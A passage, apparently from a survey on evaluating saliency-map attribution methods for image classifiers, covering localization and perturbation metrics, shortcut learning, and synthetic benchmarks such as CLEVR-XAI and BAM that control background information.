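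Object-based scores still have a clear meaning as measures of plausibility, which is agreement between maps and human annotations. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) describes the pointing game this way. The scores become ambiguous when a reader takes them as measures of faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model uses. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for attribution methods, conflates the two. It describes good maps as highlighting the regions that influence the model's predictions and thereby aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning, but a map can do both only if the model uses what a person would use.

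### Does high accuracy show that the model uses the object?

If the test images break the link between background and label, high accuracy is good evidence that a classifier did not rely on the background, because one that did would do badly on them. Ordinary test images do not break the link, which is why the classifier that used only the background in the waterbird example beat the one that used only the bill. High accuracy on ordinary images therefore does not show that a classifier uses the object, although object-based scores are often defended by assuming that it does.

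For example, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in a widely used set of 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients. The network was right 93.6 per cent of the time, but only 11.2 per cent of the Grad-CAM attribution fell on the tumour. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was 94.9 per cent, and 3.2 per cent of the attribution fell on the tumour.

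*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* had already shown that a classifier can reach high accuracy on these scans with no information about the tumour. The likely cause is that radiologists chose which slices to include, and their choices differed with the type of tumour. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the tumour. Grad-CAM marked other parts of the scan, which could mean either that it is a poor method or that the network does use those parts.

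Akter and colleagues say their results do not establish whether features outside the tumour contributed to the predictions. Small tumours could also explain some of the low scores. A uniform map's score is just the fraction of the image that the tumour covers, and Grad-CAM's coarse maps spill over the edges of a small region.

The cue can also come from the way researchers prepare the data. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* studied a common step that removes the skull from brain scans. The step improved accuracy, but it steered the network towards features that the step had introduced.

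Even perfect accuracy does not show which parts of an image a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. A saliency map that marked the central objects would have been wrong about what the network used, even though it matched the design of the data.

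### Does comparing methods on one model cancel the error?

Another defence is that a comparison between methods is valid even if the classifier uses the background. If all the methods explain the same classifier, its reliance on the background should lower all their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

Using one model does remove one source of confusion, as Han and Kim's comparison of two networks shows. Overlap was 3.55 times the level of random maps for one network and 4.20 times for the other, a difference of 18 per cent. By their replacement test, the networks differed threefold in how much they depended on the ventricle. The overlap ranked the networks correctly but greatly understated the gap. Han and Kim also used a different attribution method for each network, so the 18 per cent reflects differences between both the networks and the methods.

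The defence fails because the classifier's reliance on the background does not lower all scores equally. In the cow example, it cost the exact method 0.70 and the edge detector nothing. The same thing happens with less extreme methods. Let $a$ be the share of evidence that the classifier takes from the object. An exact method scores $a$. Suppose another method is nearly exact but wrongly moves a fraction $\beta$ of the background's attribution onto the object, perhaps because it favours sharp edges. Its score is

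$$a+\beta(1-a),$$

which is higher than the exact method's by $\beta(1-a)$. With $a=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the faulty method scores 0.37 and the exact one 0.30. The more the classifier relies on the background, the greater the advantage of the faulty method, and the advantage is zero only if $a=1$. A shared model therefore gives a fair ranking if it relies on the object alone, or if all the methods happen to err in the same way.

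Some evidence suggests that rankings on photographs are not entirely misleading. Oliva and Lago-Fernández compared five methods on MobileNet using two measures. The first was the share of top pixels inside the object's box. The second was a perturbation score, which compares the effect of removing the pixels a map ranks high with the effect of removing those it ranks low. Integrated Gradients and a linear variant scored best on both measures, and Grad-CAM scored worst. This agreement is encouraging for that network and those images, but it depends on how they removed the pixels. These results came from blurring the pixels. When they set the pixels to zero instead, Grad-CAM had the best perturbation score of the five.

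### Do perturbation tests avoid the problem?

Perturbation tests seem to avoid the four-case problem because they don't need an outline of the object. If a classifier recognizes parachutists by the blue sky, deleting the sky lowers the class score, so a map that marks the sky does well on the test. This is an advantage over localization scores. But, as the first section explained, the result also depends on how the network responds to images unlike those in its training set.

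In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so they knew exactly which pixels it used. They ranked attribution methods by their agreement with this known truth and by three perturbation tests, then computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version of the network ignored unfamiliar colours, while the other reacted to them unpredictably, as a trained network might.

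| Perturbation test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the network's reactions were unpredictable, the Insertion test's ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. The hand-built network is much simpler than a trained one, so these figures may not carry over to trained networks, but they show that a perturbation test can fail even when the network is completely understood.

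How the tester replaces removed pixels can reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that Grad-CAM scored 0.21 and Integrated Gradients 0.06 when they set the pixels to zero, but 0.20 and 0.80 when they blurred them. They explain that Grad-CAM marks compact patches, whose removal creates few artificial edges, whereas the finer maps leave isolated holes all over the picture. They consider blurring the fairer test, which is plausible, but a blurred background keeps much of its colour, and a network that recognizes blue sky could still use it.

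Different perturbation tests can also disagree about the same maps. Akter and colleagues compared ordinary training with consistency training, which teaches the network to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. Consistency training raised mass accuracy from 11 to 18 per cent. It scored better than ordinary training on Insertion, worse on Deletion, and the same on a third test, which removes whole patches. The differences in Insertion and Deletion were smaller than the variation between repeated runs on different patients.

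The results for individual tumour types suggest another problem. With ordinary training, meningiomas had high scores on both Insertion (0.96) and Deletion (0.69), while pituitary tumours had low scores on both (0.43 and 0.07). A high score is good on Insertion but bad on Deletion, so the two tests disagree about how well the maps explain each type. This may be because the network tends to label any heavily masked scan a meningioma, whichever pixels are missing. The scores would then depend more on how the network responds to masked scans than on the maps.

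On some perturbation tests, a map with no information can get the best possible score. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map marking every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged, so the network loses no confidence. They found that ROAD gave low scores to the trivial maps they tried, so not all perturbation tests have this fault.

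Han and Kim raise the more general objection that Deletion and Insertion presume the ranking is meaningful in order to evaluate it, because both tests take the pixel order from the map itself. This seems too strong, since a meaningless ranking would usually produce a poor curve. However, the curve lacks a reference point for how well a correct map would do. Arras and colleagues suggest that a perturbation test should ideally include the best order found by brute-force search, which is rarely practical for an image with thousands of pixels.

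Han and Kim's own alternative is to replace a region that an expert has marked. This test does not depend on the map, but its result also depends on how the test is designed. Replacing the ventricle only in the two video frames that experts had marked had no more effect than replacing a control region, because VideoMAE could use the other 30 frames. Replacing it in all 32 frames had twice the effect of the control.

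### When people judge the maps

People who judge maps by eye can make the same mistake as an object-based score. They may mark down a correct map because it shows a cue they did not expect, which Domeniconi and colleagues call expectation bias. In their x-ray example, the unexpected cue is a small cross, which the network uses instead of the tumour. A viewer might also make the opposite mistake and approve of a map that outlines the tumour, although the network had ignored the tumour and the method had merely picked out its edges.

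In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's photograph of a dog, Integrated Gradients marked the dog's face and Grad-CAM marked mostly grass. Most people would probably prefer the face, yet the network's confidence was 0.72 with the pixels from Grad-CAM and 0.36 with those from Integrated Gradients. Elsewhere in the same paper, they treat agreement with human annotations as support for their perturbation score. By that standard, a score that correctly rated the grass higher would have less support.

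Arras and colleagues accept that studies with human judges show how useful maps are to their readers, but argue that such studies cannot replace an objective test. Domeniconi and colleagues trace the bias to how researchers specify the task, since a map should reflect the model's prediction and not the viewer's expectation. Telling viewers this may help, but those who do not know what the network uses can still judge a map only by the picture and their own expectations.

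## Building images whose background says nothing about the class

Researchers make object-based scores fair by building training images whose backgrounds don't help predict the class. If a network trained on such images classifies well, it must be using the object, so an attribution map that marks the background is probably wrong.

### The recipe

To make one image:

1. Draw a class label, with every class equally likely.
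2. Draw an object of that class.
3. Draw a size, a rotation and a position from distributions that are the same for every class.
4. Draw a background from a single pool shared by all classes, ignoring the results of steps 1 to 3.
5. Paste the object onto the background so that it hides whatever lies beneath.
6. Save the mask, which has a 1 for every object pixel and a 0 for every other pixel, as the ground truth.

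If $o_p$, $b_p$ and $m_p$ are the values of the object, background and mask at pixel $p$, step 5 computes

$$x_p=m_p\,o_p+(1-m_p)\,b_p.$$

Since $m_p$ is either 0 or 1, each pixel comes entirely from the object or the background. Opaque pasting matters because, if the object's pixels also contained some background, a network could use the surrounding background to cancel it out.

The test images need different backgrounds from the training images. A training set is finite, so a background can appear with only one label by chance. This always happens if each background is used only once, and a large network can memorize the pairing. With six classes, the chance that a background used $k$ times gets the same label every time is $(1/6)^{k-1}$, which is 1 in 6 for two uses and about 1 in 10 million for ten. Memorized pairings don't help with new backgrounds, so a network that relies on them will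 do worse on the test images than on the training images.

### What independence guarantees

Let $Y$ be the label, $O$ the object as it appears in the image (including its size, rotation and position) and $B$ the background before pasting. Step 4 makes $B$ independent of $O$ and $Y$ jointly, which means that $p(o,y,b)=p(o,y)\,p(b)$. Summing over the labels gives $p(o,b)=p(o)\,p(b)$, and therefore

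$$p(y\mid o,b)=\frac{p(o,y,b)}{p(o,b)}=\frac{p(o,y)\,p(b)}{p(o)\,p(b)}=p(y\mid o).$$

Once the object is known, the background adds no information about the class. In the terms used for the waterbird example, the background's likelihood ratio is 1 whatever object is in front of it.

For simple shapes, this equation holds however the background is chosen, because a complete circle already determines the label "circle". Joint independence is useful because a network may extract only part of what the object shows, such as its colour or a blurred outline. Any such cue is a function $t(O)$ of the object, so $B$ is also jointly independent of $t(O)$ and $Y$. The same steps then give $p(y\mid t(o),b)=p(y\mid t(o))$, which means the background adds no information about the label to what the network extracted from the object.

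Independence from the label alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a dataset contains four kinds of image in equal numbers:

| Class | Colour of object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Red | Light |
| Circle | Blue | Dark |
| Square | Blue | Light |
| Square | Red | Dark |

Half of the circles and half of the squares are on a light background, so the background alone does not predict the class, and neither does the colour alone. But red objects are always circles on a light background and squares on a dark one. A network could classify every image correctly from the colour and background without using the shape, and a correct attribution map would then mark the background. Counting how often each background occurs with each class would not reveal the problem.

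An object's position can also create a correlation between background and class. Suppose a designer pastes birds and dogs equally often onto each landscape, but puts the birds in the sky and the dogs on the ground to make the pictures look natural. The landscape is independent of the class, but the pixels around the object now predict the class.

Even with joint independence, the shape of the visible background can still reveal the class. A pasted disc leaves a round hole in the background, and the hole's outline identifies a circle as well as the disc does. A network has to compare pixels on both sides of an edge to detect it, so a correct attribution map may include a thin band of background around the object.

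### Choosing the background

The recipe works with any pool of backgrounds, but the choice of pool affects how hard the task is and which of an attribution method's mistakes the test can detect.

| Background | What it controls | What difficulty it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform surface | All background content | Almost none | Even an edge detector can find a single object |
| One fixed texture | Content is the same in every image | Edges and bright areas outside the object | The network never sees the background vary |
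| Random noise | No recognizable content, and unlimited new samples | Variation at every pixel | Looks unlike a natural scene |
| Photographs | Content varies, but every class shares the pool | Natural colours, textures and lighting | May contain other objects, and pasted objects may not match the lighting |
| Busy drawings | Content varies, but every class shares the pool | Many small figures and sharp edges | May contain shapes that resemble the classes |

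*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) notes that a uniform background makes perturbation tests, which alter pixels, less likely to produce images unlike the training data. For example, if the tester fills a deleted region with the background colour, the result may look like another image from the same dataset.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, compared three kinds of background behind the same simple shapes: a fixed pattern of lines, a fixed wood texture, and a texture chosen for each image from 5,640 photographs. They trained the same network design on each dataset, reached nearly perfect predictions every time, and tested 13 attribution methods. To compare an attribution map with the ground truth, they rescaled each to sum to 1, then added up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. The score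 ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical maps.

| Method | Fixed lines | Fixed wood texture | Varied textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

All 13 methods scored higher on the varied textures than on the fixed wood texture, although the varied textures look like the harder test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to ignore backgrounds that kept changing. They did not test this directly, but a linear model shows why it is plausible. Let the model's output be $w_o o+w_b b+c$, where $o$ is an object pixel, $b$ is a background pixel and $c$ is a constant. If $b$ has the same value in every image, $w_b b$ is also constant,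 so training can leave $w_b$ at any value and adjust $c$ to compensate. If $b$ varies independently of the label, a non-zero $w_b$ adds noise to the output, which raises the loss, so training pushes $w_b$ towards zero.

A constant background is statistically independent of everything, as the derivation requires, but the network may still be sensitive to it, and a gradient map that marks the background may reflect that sensitivity. Varied backgrounds give stronger grounds for counting such marks as errors.

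The network has to train on images with whatever background the test will use. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) replaced the backgrounds of photographs and tested five object detectors, networks that find and name the objects in an image, without training them on the new images. On average, the detectors missed 13 per cent more objects than before on solid colours, 20 per cent more on smooth gradients and 32 per cent more on blurred noise. Even a plain background is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, although it contains nothing that could mislead a detector.

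### Shapes on Where's Waldo scenes

Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset of shapes placed on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The researchers gave each shape a random colour, rotation, size and position, used the same distribution of backgrounds for every class, and kept the training and test backgrounds separate. They made some shapes very small to challenge methods that produce coarse maps. An edge detector should do badly because the drawings are full of edges.

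They trained two older convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG11), a newer one (ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a transformer (Swin-Tiny), which relates patches of the image to one another. They then applied ten attribution methods to the four networks, all of which had reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the test images. Five of the methods were related to Grad-CAM and were computed from an early layer to get finer maps. The others were LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLift, which resembles layer-wise relevance propagation and measures contributions relative to a reference image.

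To score a map $L$ against the mask $M$, they used the cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(L,M)=\frac{\sum_p L_pM_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p L_p^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p M_p^2}},$$

which is 1 if the map is constant on the object and zero elsewhere. A uniform map scores the square root of the object's share of the image, for instance 0.1 for an object that covers 1 per cent. A map that evenly marks a fifth of the object and nothing else scores $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. That map could be exactly right if the network uses only the outline of a filled shape, and its mass accuracy would be 1. Cosine similarity thus treats every object pixel as equally important, which is an assumption about the network that the construction of the images does not establish.

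The main purpose of the dataset was to evaluate tests that researchers use when they have no ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues computed how strongly each test's scores correlated with the cosine similarity. A test that gives high scores to maps close to the mask should also be more trustworthy on photographs, where there is no reliable mask. They compared six tests:

| Test | What it rewards |
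|---|---|
| Average Drop | The network stays confident when the image is multiplied by the map |
| Complexity | The map marks little of the image |
| Coherency | The map hardly changes when recomputed on the image multiplied by the map |
| ADCC | A combination of the three tests above |
| ROAD | Confidence falls faster when the most important pixels go first than when the least important do |
| ARCC | ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop |

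ARCC, which they propose in the same paper, agreed best with the cosine similarity, and Average Drop agreed least. Both combined tests use the harmonic mean, which is low if any of its parts is low:

$$\text{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC was designed to detect trivial maps, but Domeniconi and colleagues found one that it does not detect. The map is 0.5 at every pixel except two, which are 0 and 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its ADCC score was comparable to those of real methods, whereas its ROAD and ARCC scores were low.

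ROAD has a different weakness, which is that it depends only on the ranking of the pixels. Raising every value of one map to the power of 1/8, which makes weak areas look almost as important as strong ones, left its ROAD score at 0.71 but lowered its ARCC score from 0.83 to 0.63.

ARCC's lead over ROAD may partly reflect the design of the dataset. ARCC's Complexity term rewards maps that mark little of the image, which suits a dataset with small objects, and the cosine similarity also penalizes broad maps. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds in which the importance of body parts is measured by removing them. Average Drop came last on both datasets, so the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence for preferring ARCC to ROAD.

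### CLEVR-XAI and questions that select an object

A single object on a plain surface is a weak test, because a program that only traces its outline can get a perfect score. CLEVR-XAI, the 2020 benchmark of Arras and colleagues, keeps the plain surface but puts 3 to 10 objects in each image and uses a question to select the relevant one. If the question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a correct map should mark that sphere, while an edge detector would mark the other objects too.

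The images are computer renderings of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface. The objects come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and often partly hide one another. Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time, with the lights off and a unique colour for each object, to get exact masks. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions about comparing, counting or relating objects.

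Simple questions have two masks, one for the target object and one for all objects. Complex questions have no single correct mask, so Arras and colleagues made several. In one example, the question first identifies a small brown sphere and then asks about other objects of the same size. The strictest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds the other small objects, and the next adds every shiny object, because answering the question begins with selecting the shiny objects. The widest mask contains all the objects.

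They tested the methods on a Relation Network, which uses the question when comparing pairs of image locations. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly, and the table gives the average scores for those answers. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's brightest pixels that lie inside the mask.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects |
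|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
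| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The table has eleven rows for ten methods because Excitation Backprop is equivalent to one setting of LRP. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Deconvnet is a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation.

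The two masks distinguish attribution that falls on the background from attribution that falls on the wrong object. Grad-CAM put 32 per cent of its attribution on objects but only 9 per cent on the target, so less than a third of what fell on objects fell on the right one. For Guided Backpropagation, that share was about 80 per cent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had found that Guided Backpropagation failed a test in which researchers randomize the network's weights, while Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues ranked the two methods the other way round, and suspect that randomizing the weights takes the test too far from the original prediction. Guided Backpropagation also favoured the target too strongly to have been merely tracing edges.

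Object size accounts for part of the ranking. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions whose target covered more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and Grad-CAM's from 0.09 to 0.29.

The scores are also optimistic, because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark itself. With the settings its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower. Integrated Gradients depended even more on its settings. Its mass accuracy was 0.27 with the usual black baseline image and 0.71 with a baseline of the dataset's average colour.

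The plain background explains much of this difference. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's result by the difference between the image and the baseline. The baseline here is the average colour, which is close to the grey of the surface, so the product is almost zero across the background, whatever the network does there. The method's score of 0.97 for all objects is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize an irrelevant background. Similarly, Arras and colleagues expect that gradient times input would have scored higher if they had shifted the pixel values so that the background was near zero. A varied background would not give either method this advantage.

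On complex questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the strictest mask, 0.91 with the mask of every object selected while working out the answer, and 0.96 with the mask of all objects. Part of this rise is automatic because enlarging a mask can never lower the share of attribution inside it. The methods ranked in much the same order across the masks, so the main comparison does not depend on the debatable choice of mask.

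Arras and colleagues also checked whether the target object was a fair ground truth. The answer to a question about colour is found only on the object itself, but the network might use a shadow to answer one about shape. Restricting the test to colour questions changed the mass accuracy of the three best methods by no more than 0.02. They conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question. Their argument is partly circular, because they use the attribution methods under test to determine which parts of the image the network uses. They acknowledge that shadows lie outside the masks and that the network may use some background around an object to recognize its shape, though they expect the overlaps between objects to limit this.

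### How information leaks back in

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves traces, such as mismatches in lighting, shadows, colour, scale and perspective (*Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, 2026). *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that visible paste edges substantially harmed detectors trained on such images. To address this, it used several copies of each scene that differed only in how the object was blended into the background, so that the detector would learn to ignore the edges.

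Paste edges that look the same for every class help a network find the object but not identify its class, and they are more harmful if they differ between classes. Cut-outs from photographs usually keep a thin fringe of the old background, so a cow may have a green border and a ship a blue one. The original background correlation remains around the object's edge. Zlotnikov and colleagues remove the fringe by trimming one pixel from the outline, then soften the edge, adjust the object's brightness by up to 15 per cent to match the new background, and blur the object slightly.

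The brightness adjustment makes the picture look more natural, but it also makes the object's pixels depend on the background, and an attribution test needs the two to be independent. If one class tends to be brighter than another, a network could use the background to infer the object's original brightness, and the background would then help predict the class. Harmonization networks, which adapt an object's colours to its surroundings, have the same effect. For testing attribution methods, it is better to keep the object and background independent, even if the composite looks unnatural.

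Rectangular cut-outs include more of the original background than cut-outs that follow the object's outline. In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on images with pasted objects. Its average precision, a standard detection score, was 25.7 before this training, 42.0 after training with outlined objects and 23.3 after training with whole boxes. They also tried image-editing models that repaint an object's surroundings, but these often added new objects suggested by the one in the foreground. Such a background depends on the object, which violates step 4. They instead used text descriptions to generate 144,654 backgrounds separately from the objects.

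Ready-made background collections often contain objects too. Li and colleagues sampled 200 images from BG-20k, which researchers often cite as a collection of pure backgrounds, and found recognizable objects such as roses, dolphins and butterflies in 36 per cent of them. Random pairing keeps a dolphin in the background from predicting the label, but if "dolphin" is one of the classes, pasting a butterfly onto that background makes an image with two valid labels. An attribution map for "dolphin" would then correctly mark the background, and scoring it against the butterfly's mask would count this as an error.

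Zlotnikov and colleagues exclude backgrounds in which a detector finds any objects, but objects the detector can't recognize may remain. The *Where's Waldo?* scenes have a similar problem, since a crowded drawing is likely to contain wheels and windows that look like circles and squares. A network has to distinguish these from the pasted shapes, perhaps by the pasted shapes' flat colour or crisp edges.

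An object's area can depend on its class even if the designer draws sizes from the same range for every class. A circle 40 pixels across covers about 1,257 pixels, a square 40 pixels wide covers 1,600, and an equilateral triangle with 40-pixel sides covers about 693. The network may legitimately use area because it is a property of the object, but these differences distort comparisons between classes. For example, a uniform map gets more than twice the mass accuracy on the square as on the triangle.

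Fixed positions cause a more serious problem. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) uses a dataset in which "normal" images contain only filtered noise, and "abnormal" ones also contain a circle at the top left or bottom right. A network needs to check only those two places. In a normal image, the absence of a circle there determines the class, so a correct map for "normal" could mark two patches of noise. Because a normal image has no object to outline, scoring against an object mask would count every such map as wrong.

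Masks can also be uncertain even when an object has a clear position. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) pasted handwritten digits and pictures of clothing onto textures to make one of its datasets. The original pictures had no masks, so it estimated the masks with an automatic brightness threshold. A dark part of a shirt can fall below such a threshold, and the mask then leaves it out and lets the background show through.

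Hollow shapes have exact outlines but no obviously correct mask. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the pixels inside the ring, which show the background. A mask of the ring alone penalizes a map for marking this real evidence, while a mask that includes the inside counts background pixels as part of the object. The choice has a large effect on the score. For a circle with a radius of 20 pixels and a line 3 pixels thick, the ring covers 28 per cent of the disc's area, so a map that marks the whole disc evenly has a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the ring.

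Backgrounds in a synthetic dataset can still correlate with the class, so designers have to record how they chose them. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) placed artificial patterns on tiled backgrounds and defined the classes by exact logical rules. Several networks reached over 99 per cent accuracy, but Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify the background choices and that their evaluation does not rule out that the networks relied on the backgrounds.

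### What 99 per cent accuracy proves

If the recipe has worked, a classifier that uses only the background can do no better than guessing, which gives 1 in 6 on the *Where's Waldo?* dataset. This puts a limit on how often an accurate network can ignore the object. Suppose it does so on a fraction $q$ of the images and is always right on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)+\frac{q}{6}=1-\frac{5q}{6},$$

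so an accuracy of 99 per cent requires $q$ to be no more than 0.012. The network must be getting information about the class from the object in nearly every image.

The accuracy does not show which part of the object the network uses. One corner may be enough to recognize a triangle, and a map that marks only this corner would then be correct. In an extreme case, AttributionLab's network reached perfect accuracy without using the central objects.

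Perfect accuracy does not show that the background has no effect on the score. Suppose the object always puts the correct class 8 points ahead of its only rival, and the background adds or subtracts up to 3 points at random. The correct class always wins by at least 5 points, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But when the background adds 3 points, it contributes 3 of the 11 points in the lead, and an exact attribution method should give it 27 per cent of the total. Training would do little to remove this effect, because the cross-entropy loss is below 0.007 even when the lead is only 5 points.

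High accuracy also does not rule out leaks that the training and test images share. A green fringe around every cow raises accuracy on both, and new backgrounds do not remove it. Domeniconi and colleagues say they can "reasonably assume" that the networks' decision regions match the masks. If the construction has no leaks, it is sound to assume that the class information lies inside the masks, but this does not show how much each pixel affects the score. To find that out, one has to change the background behind a fixed object and measure the trained network's response.

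## Pairing every object with every scene

In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark that let them change the background behind an object, or remove the object, and measure the trained network's response. They later renamed it BAM, for Benchmarking Attribution Methods, and put "relative feature importance" in the paper's title. The phrase refers to their central idea, which is to arrange two situations where the same object, such as a dog, matters more in one than in the other, and check whether its attribution changes accordingly. This avoids having to decide how much attribution the dog should get in a single picture, which is hard.

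The design grew out of an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the caption was correct, and trained four networks on the resulting images. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether it had relied on the captions. People judged the saliency maps in that experiment by eye, whereas Yang and Kim wanted scores.

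### One set of images, two sets of labels

Yang and Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, and pasted them at random places onto scene photographs from MiniPlaces. They used 10 object classes, including dogs, birds and backpacks, and 10 scene classes, including bedrooms, bowling alleys and bamboo forests. Each object measures between a third and a half of the scene. Yang and Kim chose scenes that did not already contain objects from the 10 object classes, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Each of the 100 pairs of object and scene has 1,000 images. The *BAM* package on PyPI splits the 100,000 images into 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation.

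Every image has an object label and a scene label. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps to predict the other. Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, both starting from the same ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. For the object network, the scene is an independent background of the kind described in the previous section. For the scene network, the scene is the target and the pasted object is the distraction. A dog pasted into a bedroom is the most important thing in the picture for the object network and irrelevant to the scene network, but an edge detector produces the same map for both.

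Yang and Kim checked that the networks had learned what they were meant to by testing them on images with the scene painted grey and on the original scene photographs, without the added objects. Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
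| Scenes without objects | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Each network's accuracy falls to chance when its target is removed and stays about the same when the distraction is removed. The object network gains 2 points when the objects are on a grey background, so the scenes had slightly hindered it.

Yang and Kim also compared the networks' output probabilities with and without the distraction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. When the prediction stayed the same, the median divergence was about $8\times10^{-8}$. However, a very confident network gives tiny divergences even when its raw scores change. With two classes, for example, a distraction that changes the correct class's lead from 16 points to 19 produces a divergence of roughly $10^{-7}$. Like high accuracy, the small divergence shows that the distraction does not affect the network's decisions, but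 it does not rule out a small effect on the raw class score.

### Commonality

Yang and Kim varied an object's importance by pasting dogs into some scene classes and leaving the others without any object. They call the share of classes with dogs the dog's commonality, $k$. If only bamboo forests have dogs, $k=0.1$ and a dog identifies the scene. If five classes have dogs, a dog narrows the ten candidates to five. If all ten have dogs, $k=1$ and a dog gives no information about the scene. They trained one scene network for each value of $k$ from 0.1 to 1 and measured how well it recognized bamboo forests with and without the dog.

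| Commonality $k$ | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim expected the dog's importance to fall as $k$ rose. It did, but almost in a single step. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points up to $k=0.6$ and by about zero from $k=0.7$ on. How common the dog was would not by itself have predicted this. At $k=0.7$ a dog still rules out three of the ten scenes, and every bamboo forest in the training set has a dog, yet the network recognized bamboo forests just as well without one.

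Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* when they pasted objects into MiniPlaces scenes. Their networks learned to ignore the object, however it was distributed, unless the two scene classes were easy to confuse, so the researchers chose bathrooms and showers. As in the experiments of Bell and colleagues, the correlation alone did not determine how much the network used the cue, so a designer who sets the commonality still has to measure the drop.

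### Model contrast score

All three of Yang and Kim's metrics start from the average attribution per pixel in the object's region. With $R_p(f,x)$ for the attribution at pixel $p$ when network $f$ classifies image $x$, and $m_p$ for the object's mask,

$$g(f,x)=\frac{\sum_p m_p\,R_p(f,x)}{\sum_p m_p}.$$

They count only positive attribution, because they are looking for importance that a method assigns wrongly. Averaging $g$ over correctly classified images gives $G(f)$, and the model contrast score (MCS) is the difference between two networks:

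$$\text{MCS}=G(f_1)-G(f_2).$$

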